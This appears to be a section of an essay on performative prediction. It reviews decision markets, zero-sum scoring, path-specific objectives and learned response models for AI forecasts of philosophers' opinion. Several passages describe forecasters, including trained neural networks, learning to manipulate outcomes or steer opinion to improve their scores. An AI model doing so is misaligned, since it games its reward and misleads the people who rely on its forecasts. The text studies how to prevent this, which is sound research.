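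In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, and the decision maker uses their forecasts to choose one. A developer could treat the figures it might publish as options and ask what share of philosophers would accept the claim after each one was published. A forecast that is already conditional on a particular publication can't change opinion by being published, but it can affect which figure the developer chooses.

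*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit by misleading a company that is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. Traders earn money by improving the previous forecast for whichever option the company takes. If this trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes what the trader believes is the worse investment, and nobody tests the lie about wind because the company didn't choose it.

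Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with a single expert if the company always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Chen and colleagues therefore give every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and divides each payment by the chance it had of taking that option. Both forecasts then count equally on average. The trader still expects 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, but the lie about wind now costs 0.32.

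For consensus forecasts, this would mean occasionally publishing a figure that the developer believed to be wrong, perhaps absurdly so, and waiting years for the result. Chen and colleagues also study a method without randomness, in which a single expert recommends an option and has an incentive to name the one the decision maker would prefer. That suits a company seeking a profit, but a developer would first have to decide what share of philosophers it wanted to accept the claim, without knowing whether the claim is true.

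### Two forecasters and one decision

Hudson proves that two equally informed forecasters can overcome the problem that Othman and Sandholm identified. In the earlier example, a foundation was choosing between two research programmes with a 50% and a 25% chance of producing agreement, and a single forecaster did better by reporting only 20% for the first.

Suppose the foundation asks two forecasters, scores them against each other, and believes the more favourable forecast for each programme. If both report 20% for the first programme, the foundation funds the second. But by reporting 50% instead, either forecaster could get the first programme funded and beat the other by 0.09. Exaggerating a programme's chances also fails, because the foundation funds that programme and the exaggerator loses to an honest rival. Hudson shows that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its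 own answers (an equilibrium), the foundation makes the same choice it would make if it knew the true chances.

If the foundation averages the forecasts instead, Hudson's guarantee still holds for two forecasters under mild conditions. Three or more might all understate the better programme's chances, and no single forecaster could raise the average enough to get it funded. Cooperation helps in this case, because several forecasters could correct the average together and profit from doing so.

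Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can provide this guarantee. A developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. For example, rewarding each of two models for its own accuracy would not create it.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. To make manipulation easy to learn, the training accounted for how each forecast affected the choice of action. Without a rival, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the time of that fall. With a rival, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

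A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a network against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient at reducing manipulation, because a change in the outcome affects both copies' penalties equally, so the effect cancels out. When the two copies gave slightly different forecasts, manipulation fell faster and further. Hudson suspects this is because the decision maker then tried a wider range of actions.

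These networks were far simpler than language models, and Hudson says the next step is to use more complex environments, especially ones with real-world data. A test on a language model could begin with simulated readers, which can react to thousands of forecasts in a day. The model might learn to stop steering in the simulation but not outside it, so researchers would also have to measure its effect on real people.

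### Forecasters that can do more than forecast

The methods so far assume that a forecaster can affect opinion only through its forecast. A model that also tutors students and comments on draft papers has other ways to make its forecast come true. Zero-sum scoring could even encourage it to use them, because once both forecasts are fixed, a model raises its score by moving opinion towards its own forecast and away from its rival's.

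*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies a similar problem in prediction markets. For example, an employee who has bet that a product launch will fail has a reason to sabotage it. The paper identifies all the proper scoring rules that never reward participants for harming whoever runs the market. In the worst case, this protection multiplies the mechanism's cost by a factor roughly proportional to the number of participants.

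The expense would matter less in training, where rewards aren't paid in money. But the rules depend on what counts as harm. A company knows it wants its launch to succeed, but an AI developer doesn't know whether it would be better or worse for more philosophers to believe in machine consciousness.

### Leaving influence out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a way to exclude any reward that a system gains by a chosen causal route. A consensus forecast affects its own penalty by two routes, because the developer compares it with later opinion and it also changes that opinion. To exclude the second route, the developer uses a causal model to estimate what opinion would have been if the system had taken some default action, and scores the forecast against that estimate.

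The best forecast depends on the default. If the default is to publish nothing, the best forecast is the baseline, which is 60% on the straight line. A counterfactual oracle has the same target, but its developer measures opinion when no forecast is published instead of estimating it. If the default is to publish a forecast of 50%, 56% of philosophers would have accepted the claim, so the model learns to forecast 56%. After that forecast is published, 58.4% accept it. If the default is always the model's previous forecast, the method amounts to ordinary retraining.

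Like a counterfactual oracle, a path-specific objective removes the reward for influence, but the system can still have influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes the resulting system as not intending to use the protected part of the world, which here is philosophical opinion.

A developer might want to exclude the effect of people deferring to the model's figure but still let the model benefit from giving good arguments. Suppose a forecast of 50% raises acceptance from 30% to 40%, and the figure accounts for 6 points of the rise and the arguments for 4. If the developer excluded only the figure's effect, it would score the forecast against 34%. The model could then reduce its penalty by writing more persuasive arguments, whether or not they were sound. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to exclude both effects.

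To estimate either effect, the developer would need experiments with different groups of readers, such as those described earlier.

### Learning how opinion responds

*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of the field, describes two views of the influence of predictions. The "appraisal" view treats this influence as potentially good, while the "mitigation" view calls for modelling people's responses and adjusting the predictions accordingly.

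Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study how to learn those responses from data. The developer trains a second model to predict the survey result from the facts about each question and the forecast philosophers saw. This second model may predict poorly if it is trained only on historical data, because a new forecasting model can change the relationship between the facts and the result. As described earlier, the published forecasts also have to vary for reasons unrelated to the merits of the claims.

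If the developer's estimate of the influence weight is wrong, part of the incentive to steer remains. Suppose the true weight is 0.4 but the developer believes it is 0.2. After a forecast of 80% and a survey result of 68%, the developer calculates a baseline of (0.68 − 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8, or 65%, instead of 60%. If it scores the model against this corrected figure, the forecast still shifts the result it is scored against, with an effective influence weight of 0.25. By Chan's formula, the model then does best by forecasting 65%, which is much closer to the true baseline than 80% but still exaggerates the majority. If the developer instead overestimates w at 0.5, the model does best by forecasting about 58.6%, which understates the majority.

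Finding the steep part of a bandwagon curve means testing many figures. To measure the response to eight figures with a standard error of 2 points each, the developer would need about 625 philosophers per figure, or 5,000 for a single question. Combining data from several questions would help only if philosophers responded similarly to forecasts on different topics, such as free will and machine consciousness. Their trust in the model could also change, so a curve measured in 2027 might be wrong by 2040.

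A developer who knew the curve could use it to avoid steering or to steer more effectively. Treutlein and Hudson note that some recent methods estimate people's responses in order to find the performatively optimal forecast. On the bandwagon curve, even a developer with good intentions would have to choose which of the three accurate forecasts to publish. The developer could publish the whole curve instead, but philosophers would react to that too, and experiments that showed people one figure at a time would not have measured that reaction.
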